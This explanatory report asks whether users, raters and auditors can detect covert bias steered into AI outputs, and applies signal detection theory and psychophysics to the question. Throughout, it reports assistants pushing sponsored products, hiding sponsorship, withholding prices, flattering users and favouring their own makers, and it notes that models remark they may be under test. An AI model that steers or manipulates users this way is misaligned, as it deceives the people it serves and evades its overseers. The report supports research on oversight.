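# Can people detect subtle, systematic bias steered into AI outputs?

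## What a steer is and who is expected to notice it

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude which product to buy, what a news story means and whether to change jobs. The company that makes the AI language model behind a chatbot, or a business that builds a service on that model, can make the answers favor a product, an opinion or its own interests. Answers can also become biased without anyone planning it. Safeguards often depend on a reader, a worker paid to grade answers or an auditor noticing the bias, and it takes experiments to find out how well people do this.

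Suppose an online shop's assistant recommends kettles from five sellers, whose kettles suit most customers equally well. An even-handed assistant would put each seller first in about 20 of every 100 conversations, but this one puts a particular seller first in 35. Each answer is reasonable on its own. The kettle has good reviews and a fair price, and a customer who asks why it came first gets true reasons. Yet in about 15 of every 100 conversations, that seller comes first for a reason unrelated to the kettles.

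The lean in this example is a steer, meaning a consistent push in a model's outputs toward one option, view or interest, whatever caused it. A steer is covert when nobody discloses it to the people reading the outputs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used a narrower definition in the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes the passage, which forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" and counts selective emphasis and the concealment of relevant facts as steering. That version is no longer current; OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* accompanied a reorganised text in October 2026. The definition in this report doesn't require an agenda, because readers face the same lean whether or not it has a purpose.

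A steer differs from a factual error. Anyone can catch a wrong price by looking it up, but checking facts won't reveal the kettle assistant's steer, because the assistant wrote nothing false. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that an accurate response can still manipulate, and that evaluations that measure honesty as accuracy will mostly miss the manipulation. They define manipulation as action meant to influence beliefs, desires or emotions for reasons beyond truth-telling.

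A steer is also different from random variation. Models choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. An even-handed kettle assistant would put a given seller first about 20 times in 100 conversations, usually between 12 and 28. Over many conversations these random deviations cancel out, while a steer keeps pushing in the same direction and its effect adds up. Over a few conversations the two look alike. In ten conversations, a steered assistant should put the favoured seller first three or four times instead of twice, but an even-handed assistant would do so three or more times by chance in about a third of such batches. The tests of leading models in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) have the same limit. They can show that a set of answers leans, but not whether any particular answer in the set was biased.

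### Forms of a steer

The simplest kind of steer is in what the AI recommends. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, instructed a flight-booking assistant to prioritise airlines that paid a commission. The instruction was in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the business running the service that the customer does not normally see. The assistant had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The models rarely gave false information about flights, though some praised the sponsored one disproportionately.

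A model can also steer users through its choice of evidence. In one of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user with an interesting job at one AI company has an offer of better-paid but duller work at another. The user asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with short summaries. One relevant paper, "Crafting a Job", describes how employees reshape their own roles. It helps the case for leaving because it suggests that a dull job need not stay dull. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A second model rated the summaries of this paper from 0 (argues for staying) to 100 (argues for leaving), and they averaged 60 in the first case and 53 in the second. The user has nothing to object to, because the paper is real and the summary is fair.

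Tone, length and caveats can also steer readers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, told shopping assistants to promote randomly chosen books, then compared how the assistants described those books and others. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for the promoted books, and their descriptions were 67 words longer. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for the other books, and flat, perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. The assistants rarely invented claims outright. When they were told to hide the promotion, the gap in length fell to 29 words and the gap in perfunctory descriptions to 8 points. The assistants still used the same techniques, but to a lesser degree, so the size of a steer matters as much as its form.

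Omission leaves even less evidence in the text. Some of the models Wu and colleagues tested withheld prices when a comparison would have made the sponsored flight look worse, and in 98% of cases Claude 4.5 Opus did not mention that a recommendation was sponsored.

Flattery pushes toward whatever the user already thinks or hopes. Eshuijs and colleagues produced it by asking a model to comment on a poem and adding that the user really liked it. Because the direction of the push differs from user to user, the opinions a model expresses across all its users could balance exactly even while each user was being steered.

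Other steers favour the model or its maker. Eshuijs and colleagues' test set includes answers that quietly promote AI assistance as the best solution to the user's problem. Finke and Casper gave models news stories that reflected badly on AI companies. In one, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. DeepSeek's own model was asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, and it answered no. Its reasons were that the accusation was unproven and came from a competitor, and that OpenAI faced lawsuits over scraping too. Finke and Casper chose this as an extreme case from their data, but a fair-minded person might make each of these arguments.

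### Where a steer comes from

An operator (a business that runs a service on a model) can steer the model's output just by asking it to. Wu and colleagues did this with only a suggestion in the system prompt. The commercial motive already exists. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began a pilot of adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. Sellers can also influence a model from outside, through the product text it reads. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) estimates that authority claims, such as invented clinical evidence, have an effect equivalent to about 0.17 rating points of product quality.

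Bias may also come from training data. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might accidentally make a model favour it by training on internal text in which employees speak unusually well of their employer. Other possibilities they consider are that the company builds in the bias deliberately, or that a model with information about its own identity starts to give answers that protect its maker's reputation without being trained to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) offers some support for a role for identity. It found that models favoured candidates and technologies linked to whichever model they identified as. Finke and Casper's experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

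Training on human preferences can also produce a steer, and the raters who are supposed to catch it may help create it. A rater is a person paid to score or compare outputs. The developer has a model write two answers to the same prompt and asks a rater which is better. The developer then uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. In the usual formulation, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's, and training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far this training changes the model. Raters need not see any of the answers in this last stage.

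Training can turn raters' slight preference into a much stronger one in the model. Suppose that two answers differ only in a touch of flattery, that the model at first writes each equally often, and that raters pick the flattering one 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score the flattering answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training that reached its mathematical optimum would multiply the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the odds rise more than sevenfold and the model flatters in 88% of its answers. Real training is messier, but a model can learn to flatter even when raters like flattery only slightly and don't know that they do.

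### Three kinds of overseer

An overseer is anyone whose judgment others rely on to catch a steer. Users, raters and auditors all fill this role, but they work from very different evidence.

A user sees a few outputs and has nothing to compare them with. The person weighing the Anthropic offer gets one list of papers and cannot see the list they would have received if the companies had been swapped. Asking again, or asking a friend who uses the same assistant, helps little because the answer comes from the same model. Finke and Casper observe that people's biases are diverse, whereas a model's biases are repeated identically across hundreds of millions of copies.

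Raters usually choose between two answers, which helps them notice a steer when only one answer has it. But both answers often come from the same model, and if both are steered the same way, comparing them won't reveal it. Raters are also asked to pick the better answer, and they may honestly prefer the steered one, which may be longer, warmer and more confident. Raters who score one answer at a time have nothing to compare it with. Eshuijs and colleagues describe the same handicap in the AI models that developers now widely use as substitute raters.

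An auditor can put thousands of questions to a model and change one detail at a time. Finke and Casper tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 unfavourable news stories, with 25 ways of asking, and had other models score how favourable each answer was to the company concerned. They then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were to their own maker than other companies' models were. On their scale, 0 means no partiality and 1 means that a model is wholly favourable to its maker and wholly unfavourable to everyone else. Models from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of partiality in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. Finke and Casper call such behaviour "undetectable through normal interactions", which is a reasonable inference from the size of the effects, but they did not test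 it by showing the answers to human readers.

Auditors can also miss a steer. They mostly query models through a programming interface, and *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* warns that their findings may not hold for the web version that the public uses. Salvi and colleagues write that an auditor without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs will struggle to establish what the system was built to do. Auditors' queries may also look like tests to the model. In at least 23 of Finke and Casper's samples, two Claude models remarked that the user might be testing them, for example with a fabricated document.

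### Four questions that studies often merge

Failing to detect a steer can mean several things, the first of which is sensing no bias at all. Researchers can measure this with a yes-or-no question after the task, but the answers depend partly on how suspicious a person is in general. Someone who distrusts every chatbot will report bias in an even-handed one too. Signal detection theory accounts for this by separating sensitivity, the ability to tell steered outputs from unsteered ones, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before saying "steered".

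Sensing a bias is also different from identifying what it favoured. A customer may feel that the kettle assistant was pushing something but name the wrong seller. Some studies combine the two in one score by counting everyone who reports no bias as having identified nothing, which makes the result hard to interpret. With five sellers, a score of 20% could mean that a fifth of customers noticed the steer and all of them named the right seller, or that every customer sensed some bias and guessed the seller. The remedies would differ, since in the first case most customers need a reason to look for bias, while in the second they need a way to work out which seller it favours.

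Whether the steer influenced anyone is a separate question, and people's own reports cannot settle it, because a customer who bought the favoured kettle might have bought it anyway. Researchers therefore compare the choices of people who received steered answers with those of people who did not, or with the rate expected by chance. Either result is possible whether or not people noticed the steer. Someone may notice it and still follow it because the product looks good, or miss it and buy something else.

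The last question is whether knowing about a steer reduces its influence, and every disclosure policy depends on the answer. Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment is unusual in measuring all four things, and it tests this one in two ways. Some participants got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels while they shopped, which tests whether people can resist a steer while deciding. Every participant learned the truth afterwards and could then give up the chosen book for cash, which tests whether people will reverse a choice they have already made.

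## How signal detection theory measures an observer

Signal detection theory calculates an observer's sensitivity and criterion from a record of which outputs the observer called steered and which were steered. According to *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, researchers use it widely to evaluate human operators, machines and combinations of the two.

### From evidence to a score

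Each judgment has one of four outcomes. If the output is steered, the observer scores a hit by calling it steered and a miss by calling it fair. If the output is unsteered, calling it steered is a false alarm and calling it fair is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of steered outputs that the observer calls steered, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of unsteered outputs that the observer calls steered. These two rates describe all four outcomes, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

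The model assumes that each output gives the observer some amount of evidence that it was steered, represented by a single number x. A gushing adjective might raise x, and a frank caveat might lower it. Fair outputs produce evidence too, since an honest recommendation can sound like a sales pitch. So x varies among both fair and steered outputs, but its average is higher for steered ones. In the simplest version, x follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve for each type of output, and the two curves have the same spread. The units are arbitrary, so we can set the average for fair outputs to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The average for steered outputs is then d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the observer's sensitivity. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the observer can only guess. The larger d′ is, the less the curves overlap.

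The observer says "steered" whenever x exceeds some cut-off k. If Φ(y) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below y, then

F = Φ(−k) and H = Φ(d′ − k).

The function z reverses Φ, turning a proportion back into a position on the curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Applying it to both rates gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting removes the cut-off:

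d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The criterion c is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

When c is 0, the observer's miss rate on steered outputs equals their false-alarm rate on fair ones. A positive c means the observer needs a lot of evidence before saying "steered", and a negative c means they say it readily.

An observer with a d′ of 1 and a cut-off at 0 catches 84% of steered outputs and wrongly flags 50% of fair ones. With the cut-off at 1, these rates fall to 50% and 16%, and with it at 2, they fall to 16% and 2%. The same ability can therefore produce a hit rate of 84% or 16%.

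Plotting H against F for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the observer is guessing, the curve is a diagonal line where H equals F. It bows toward the top left corner, where H is 1 and F is 0, as the observer gets better at telling steered outputs from fair ones. Researchers can trace the curve by asking people how confident they are and treating each confidence level as a different cut-off. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen steered output gives the observer stronger evidence of steering than a randomly chosen fair one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. In the equal-variance model it equals Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.76 when d′ is 1.

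### Why a hit rate needs a false-alarm rate

Suppose a study finds that 20% of people who used a steered assistant reported bias. If 20% of people who used a fair assistant also reported bias, d′ is 0, and people did not tell the two assistants apart. If only 5% of the fair assistant's users reported bias, d′ is 0.8, and if 1% did, it is about 1.5, a respectable score. If 30% did, d′ is negative, because the fair assistant looked more suspicious than the steered one. A study that tests only the steered assistant cannot distinguish these cases.

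An experiment with AI teammates shows that a hit rate alone can mislead. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into three-member text chats to rank survival items, discuss an ethical dilemma or write creatively. Participants weren't told that some teammates were AI agents. Afterwards they judged each teammate to be human or AI, or answered "not sure". They correctly identified 31.7% of the AI teammates but also judged 27.6% of the humans to be AI, which gives a d′ of 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257). These rates count "not sure" as a failure to say "AI", but leaving those answers out barely changes d′.

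### Lie detection as a worked example

Psychologists have studied lie detection for decades, and the task resembles an overseer's. A judge must decide whether a stranger's statement is honest, with no way to check it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, none of whom had training or technical aids. On average, judges called 47% of lies deceptive and 61% of truths honest.

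If a lie is the signal, H is 0.47. Judges called the remaining 39% of truths lies, so F is 0.39. The corresponding z values are −0.08 and −0.28, which gives

d′ = −0.08 − (−0.28) ≈ 0.20 and c = −½(−0.08 − 0.28) ≈ 0.18.

The unrounded rates, 47.55% and 61.34%, give a d′ of 0.23. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each of the 207 groups of judges with suitable data and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. An observer with a d′ of 0.24 can judge at most about 55% of statements correctly when half are lies, compared with 50% by guessing. The positive criterion reflects what deception researchers call truth bias, a tendency to believe what people say.

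The studies in this meta-analysis also support separating d′ from c. Groups that caught more lies tended to misjudge more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53), so the groups differed mostly in how suspicious they were. The share of statements a group believed was unrelated to its overall accuracy. If Bond and DePaulo had looked only at how many lies each group caught, the suspicious groups would have seemed skilled.

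Two of their comparisons are relevant to written advice. Judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who heard or watched the speaker, so the low scores are not caused by faces and voices distracting people from the words. Judges who had some earlier exposure to the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had none. Still, the cues that help people detect lies may not help them detect steering, because a liar usually knows that the statement is false, whereas a steered answer may contain nothing false.

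### What moves the criterion

An observer can change the criterion at will, and some settings serve a given purpose better than others. If a proportion p of outputs are steered, the setting that minimises the total cost of errors is

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)].

When half the outputs are steered and both errors are equally bad, the best c is 0. If only 1% are steered, an observer with a d′ of 1.5 who wants to be right as often as possible should raise c to about 3, and would then catch about one steered output in a hundred. Answering "fair" nearly every time maximises accuracy but is useless for oversight. At this 1% rate, c = 0 would be best only if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A rater whose employer penalises wrongful flags but never learns of missed steers has an incentive to treat false alarms as worse than misses.

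Real observers respond to payoffs, though not always enough. In the visual-search experiments of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, but frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

Expectations, even false ones, also affect how readily people report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers told searchers that some of their correct "nothing there" answers had been misses. The searchers then reported targets more readily. In a mammogram-screening task, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report too many targets. A user who has just read about hidden advertising in chatbots may likewise start to report it too readily. That would raise both hits and false alarms, and only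 a comparison with fair outputs could show whether the user had also become better at telling biased outputs from fair ones.

Much of this research has studied rare targets, because tumours in screening scans and weapons in luggage are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images somewhat like baggage X-rays missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults who looked for tools among other objects (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). Half of them could not correct a response after making it. The table gives that group's results, with d′ and c calculated from its average rates.

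| Share of images with a target | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled while sensitivity stayed the same. The false-alarm rates come from a handful of errors at each level, so the match in d′ is partly luck, but Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger body of evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made the criterion stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, which suggests the average shift is somewhat inflated.

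Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff let the other half of their participants press a key to reverse their previous response, and misses in the rarest condition fell to 10%. They concluded that people had often seen the tool but had answered "absent" too quickly, out of habit. They also acknowledged that new experiments by Wolfe's group complicated this explanation, because miss rates stayed fairly high even when hasty answers were penalised. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) periodically asked 60 people whether they had been thinking about something else during the last search. In most of their analyses, these lapses accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since encouraging suspicion would do little for an auditor whose attention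 has drifted by the two-hundredth answer.

Moving the criterion to detect more targets also produces more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including pairing searchers and slowing them down. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also raised false alarms.

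It is unclear whether rarity makes readers of AI text miss steers in the same way. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial strengthened the effect, presumably because it kept reminding people how seldom a target appeared, but users and raters rarely learn whether an output was steered. Rarity can also have the opposite effect when people sort items along a continuum without feedback, because they stretch the category to include milder cases as clear ones become scarce. Bias comes in degrees, unlike the presence of a tool in a picture, so an auditor who reads hundreds of mostly fair answers might begin to flag harmless phrasing.

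### False alarms when steers are rare

The rarity of steered outputs also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct, even if the observer's behaviour does not change. Suppose that 1% of outputs are steered and that an overseer has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. This overseer is capable, with a d′ of about 1.5, far above that of the average lie detector. Of 10,000 outputs, the overseer flags 60 of the 100 that are steered and 990 of the 9,900 that are fair. About 6% of these 1,050 alarms are correct.

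A stricter criterion makes alarms more reliable, but the overseer misses more steered outputs. If the same overseer cuts the false-alarm rate to 1%, the hit rate falls to about 21%. Then 18% of alarms are correct, but nearly four-fifths of the steered outputs go undetected. At the original rates, most alarms would be correct only if more than one output in seven were steered.

Experiments usually hide this problem by making half the items targets. In studies with equal numbers of lies and truths, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were right 56% of the time when they called a statement a lie. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines their data with attention to this reliance on equal numbers. If only 1% of statements were lies and judges performed at the average rates in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, about 1.2% of accusations would be correct. So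 a complaint from one user is weak evidence that an AI was steered, even when that user is fairly perceptive.

### Sensitivity to AI authorship

Researchers have begun to calculate d′ for people reading text from language models, but mostly to measure how well they distinguish it from human writing rather than how well they detect bias in it. The most detailed example, *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), uses a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by their written answers.

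The texts were answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, such as why a character said something untrue. Zhao and colleagues kept only correct answers, so that mistakes would not reveal the writer. Each of 3,824 people read one story and two answers, one by a person and one by a model, and was told to pick out either the AI's answer or the human's. For answers by OpenAI's GPT-4, d′ was 1.36 when people looked for the AI and 1.10 when they looked for the human. For the newer GPT-5, these scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27.

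These numbers need converting before they can be compared with the lie-detection figure. A judge who sees both texts has more information than a judge who sees one, so researchers usually divide d′ by √2 to correct for this. Zhao and colleagues did not make this correction. With it, the scores are about 0.96 and 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.54 and 0.19 for GPT-5. An unbiased judge with these scores would choose correctly about 75% and 71% of the time against GPT-4, and 65% and 55% against GPT-5. People trying to tell a human's text from GPT-5's therefore did about as well as people trying to spot a lie.

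A low d′ can mean that the texts hardly differ or that readers overlook the differences. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to identify the author from 12 features, including length, punctuation and typing errors. It was 98% accurate for GPT-4 and still 93% for GPT-5, so most of the identifying information remained in the text. GPT-4's answers had been longer than people's, and readers kept treating length as a sign of AI even though it no longer distinguished GPT-5's answers. When asked to find the AI's answer, frequent chatbot users did better and gave more weight to punctuation and typing errors.

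Yan and colleagues found a similar gap in their group chats. The conversations contained enough information for a computer to classify teammates accurately, but participants relied on weak cues such as how fast someone replied. Yet they rated AI teammates as slightly less human than real people on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.10 against 5.40, so they had picked up some information that their yes-or-no judgments did not reflect. Yan and colleagues also conclude that detection was uniformly poor across individuals, but each person judged only two teammates, far too few to measure anyone's d′.

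GPT-4, one of the AI judges in Zhao and colleagues' study, had a d′ of −1.11 when it had to find the human's answer. A score that far below zero means that it could tell the texts apart but reversed the labels, taking the longer answer for the human's. In a choice between two texts, the criterion measures preference for one position, and GPT-4's negative criterion meant that it favored the first. GPT-5 made neither mistake and outscored the human judges, with a d′ above 2 in both tasks.

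Neither of these studies measures how well people detect bias. Someone talking to ChatGPT already knows that a machine is writing but still has to judge whether its advice is biased. A model could write in an obviously artificial style without favouring anything, or pass for a human while promoting a product. So people's sensitivity to bias could be higher or lower than these figures.

A steer may also leave much less information in a single text than authorship does. Suppose a customer correctly suspects which kettle seller an assistant is steered to favor, but sees only which seller it names first. The steered assistant names the favored seller first in 35% of conversations, and a fair one does so in 20%. If the customer answers "steered" exactly when that seller comes first, H is 0.35, F is 0.20 and d′ is 0.46. More skill or attention could not improve on this from a single ranking, because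 the customer has no other evidence.

### Where the model strains for text

The equal-variance assumption suits faint tones and dim lights better than steered AI outputs. A researcher can make every tone in a set equally faint, but steered outputs vary, and a few may be blatant while most look ordinary. If 20% of steered outputs are always detected and the other 80% are indistinguishable from fair ones, a cautious observer who flags 1% of fair outputs will flag about 21% of steered ones, for a d′ of 1.5. If the same observer becomes suspicious and flags 40% of fair outputs, the hit rate rises to 52% and d′ falls to 0.3. The formula then shows a large drop in ability when only the criterion has changed. Reporting the whole ROC curve, or H and F alongside any d′, avoids this error.

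Combining people who have different criteria distorts the score too. Suppose two readers both have a d′ of 1, but the suspicious one has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, while the trusting one has rates of 16% and 2%. Averaging their rates gives 50% and 26%, which yields a d′ of only 0.64. Experiments that collect one or two judgments from each participant have to combine people in a similar way, so they can understate what a typical individual can do.

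The model also reduces everything a reader notices to one quantity, and the wording of the question should not affect the distance between the two curves. Zhao and colleagues' results conflict with this. With GPT-5, the instruction to pick the AI's answer from a pair produced nearly three times the d′ of the instruction to pick the human's, although the two tasks are logically the same. Asking "Is this biased?" and asking "Is this fair?" might likewise give different estimates of the same reader's sensitivity.

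The theory also assumes that judgments are independent and that the observer's criterion stays fixed. But a customer who sees the same seller listed first in a third answer may start to doubt all three, and someone who has caught one hidden advert will read the next answer differently. Because steering biases outputs in a consistent direction, memories of earlier answers can be real evidence, which a score based on isolated outputs leaves out.

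Finally, measuring F requires a set of unsteered outputs, and researchers have to decide what counts as unsteered. Lie-detection researchers know who lied, and Zhao and colleagues knew who wrote each answer. For a steer, the comparison might be the same model without the sponsor's instruction, but that model may have leanings of its own. The resulting d′ would measure how well people detect the added bias, and only for a bias of that size. How detection grows with the size of the bias has to be measured separately, and psychologists summarise that relationship in a psychometric function.

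## How small a difference in text can people perceive?

Psychologists developed the psychometric function for weights, lights and sounds, which they could measure with instruments. Researchers have since applied it to the tone of words, but applying it to bias is harder because bias in a paragraph is not a physical quantity that an instrument can measure.

### Just-noticeable differences

In the nineteenth century, the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber had people compare lifted weights. He found that the smallest difference they could feel grew in proportion to the weight:

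ΔI = kI,

where I is the starting weight, ΔI is the smallest noticeable increase and k is a constant. If k is 0.02, someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 needs a difference of 20 grams when the starting weight is a kilogram. This relationship is Weber's law, and ΔI is the just-noticeable difference. The law also works fairly well for the brightness of lights and the pitch of sounds, except near the limits of perception.

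In 1860, Gustav Fechner built a scale of sensation by treating every just-noticeable difference as an equal step. On this scale, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If the just-noticeable difference is 2% of the weight (k = 0.02), doubling any weight is about 35 steps, whether from 100 to 200 grams or from one to two kilograms.

If Weber's law applied to text, an extra superlative would be easier to notice in a dry product description than in a gushing one. That is plausible, but abstract quantities don't always follow the law. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for scatter plots, where people are better at seeing small differences in correlation (how closely the points follow a line) when the correlation is high.

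The same person will notice a given difference on one occasion and miss it on another, so researchers need many trials at several sizes of difference. In the usual design, called two-alternative forced choice, participants must pick which of two items has more of some quality. In a hearing test in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, for example, listeners hear two bursts of noise and pick the one that contains a brief silence. When there is no difference, people are right half the time by guessing. As the difference grows, their accuracy rises from 50% toward 100%. Researchers often define the just-noticeable difference as the size at which people are right 75% of the time, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

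Signal detection theory gives this percentage a meaning in terms of d′. The participant compares the evidence from the two items and picks the item with more. The gap between the two amounts of evidence averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2 because each item adds its own random variation. So

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2),

and 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. The choice of 75% is only a convention. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, a study of depth perception, puts the threshold at a d′ of 1, or 76% correct.

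People's accuracy falls gradually toward chance as a difference shrinks below the threshold. If d′ is proportional to the size of the difference, people would still be right 63% of the time at half the just-noticeable difference and 53% of the time at a tenth of it. Carelessness can make a threshold look higher than it is. A reader who skims and guesses on one pair in ten needs a d′ of 1.08 on the other pairs to reach 75% overall, which raises their measured threshold by 13%.

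Forced choice largely removes the effect of the criterion, since suspicious and trusting people alike must pick one of the two items. In yes-or-no tests, the criterion can still affect the results. Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, had 74 people look for faint grey circles on a checkerboard. Tarasi and colleagues compared the usual yes-or-no methods, which count only hits, with versions in which half the checkerboards had no circles, so that false alarms counted too. The usual methods overestimated thresholds because they didn't separate differences in people's criteria from differences in their eyesight.

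Trials that are far too easy or too hard reveal little about a threshold. An adaptive staircase avoids them by basing each difference on the participant's previous answers. A common rule, which *PSYCHOACOUSTICS* credits to Levitt, shrinks the difference after two correct answers in a row and enlarges it after any error. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the chance of two in a row is p². The staircase settles where moves in either direction are equally likely, so p² = 0.5 and p is about 0.71. This threshold is slightly more lenient than 75% and corresponds to a d′ of 0.77.

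### A threshold for the tone of words

The closest measurement for language concerns sentiment, or how positive or negative a word sounds. In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2016) scored 3,207 English words and short phrases using best–worst scaling. People saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative, which is enough to order five of the six possible pairs. Ten people judged each of the 6,414 sets of four.

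A term's score, which can range from −1 to 1, is the proportion of times people chose it as most positive minus the proportion of times they chose it as most negative. "Would be very easy" scored 0.431, "did not harm" 0.194 and "severe" −0.833. Only 80% of individual answers matched the majority's choice, but the scores were very stable. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad split the answers into two random halves, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

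They then examined how often people treated the higher-scoring of two terms as the more positive one. People did so about half the time when the scores were nearly equal, and more often as the gap widened. The researchers defined the least perceptible difference as the gap above which they could be 99.9% confident that people agreed with the ranking more than half the time. It came to 0.069, or about 3.5% of the scale's range. *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling* (2016), by the same researchers, gives similar figures for terms from English tweets (0.080) and Arabic tweets (0.087). For comparison, adding an adverb such as "very" or "fairly" to a positive word changed its score by 0.2 on average, but by less than 0.069 in more than a quarter of cases.

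This threshold is much more lenient than the 75% standard. It marks the point where a crowd's choices reliably beat chance, which can happen even when each person is barely better than guessing. It also depends on how much data the researchers collect. Agreement of 55% would pass their test with about 1,000 independent judgments, and 50.5% would pass with 100,000. A larger study could have found a smaller threshold even if its readers were no more perceptive.

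They also found that agreement passed 90% when scores differed by 0.4. If the curve has the usual cumulative normal shape, agreement reaches 75% at a difference of roughly 0.21, three times the published threshold. This figure describes the average person, and individuals presumably vary around it. It may also be slightly too low, because the same answers produced both the scores and the agreement rates.

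The people in these studies judged isolated terms and knew which quality to look for. Readers of AI advice have a harder task, because they can see that "excellent" is more positive than "good" but can't tell from the word alone whether a recommended kettle is excellent.

### Choosing a unit for bias

To plot a psychometric function for steering, researchers need to measure how strongly each text leans. Several measures are possible, but each leaves something out.

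One measure of a steer's size is the share of outputs that favour a particular choice. By this measure, the kettle assistant's steer is 15 percentage points, from 20% to 35%. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, set the bias of simulated hiring recommendations this way, at neutral, moderate and severe levels. The share is easy to count and applies to any recommendation, but it describes a batch of outputs rather than a single text. An answer that names the favoured seller first looks the same whether the assistant does so 35% or 95% of the time. Equal rises in percentage points can also differ in how easy they are to detect. For a customer who sees one ranking and knows which seller to suspect, a rise from 20% to 35% gives a d′ of 0.46, while a rise from 1% to 16% gives a d′ of 1.33.

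Researchers can also measure differences in how a text treats the favoured option and its rivals. Word counts are objective, and best–worst scaling can provide a unit for measuring tone. But a difference isn't necessarily bias, because a complicated product may deserve a longer description and a good one may deserve more praise. These measures also miss steering that works by omitting a fact or choosing which studies to cite. For example, an assistant may leave out a cheaper flight and describe the remaining flights in the same tone.

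A third approach is to have a panel rate each text, for instance from 0 (strongly favours one option) to 100 (strongly favours the other). This can capture wording, selection and emphasis in a single number. But it relies on the same human perception that is being tested, so a steer that the panel overlooks won't show up in the ratings. Panel members' own opinions also affect their ratings. Averaging many ratings solves part of the problem, because it can reveal differences that individuals often miss, as it did for sentiment. Giving the panel the facts that a text omits would also help. Comparisons may work better than ratings. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) found that best–worst scaling, which uses comparisons, gave more reliable sentiment scores from the same number of judgments.

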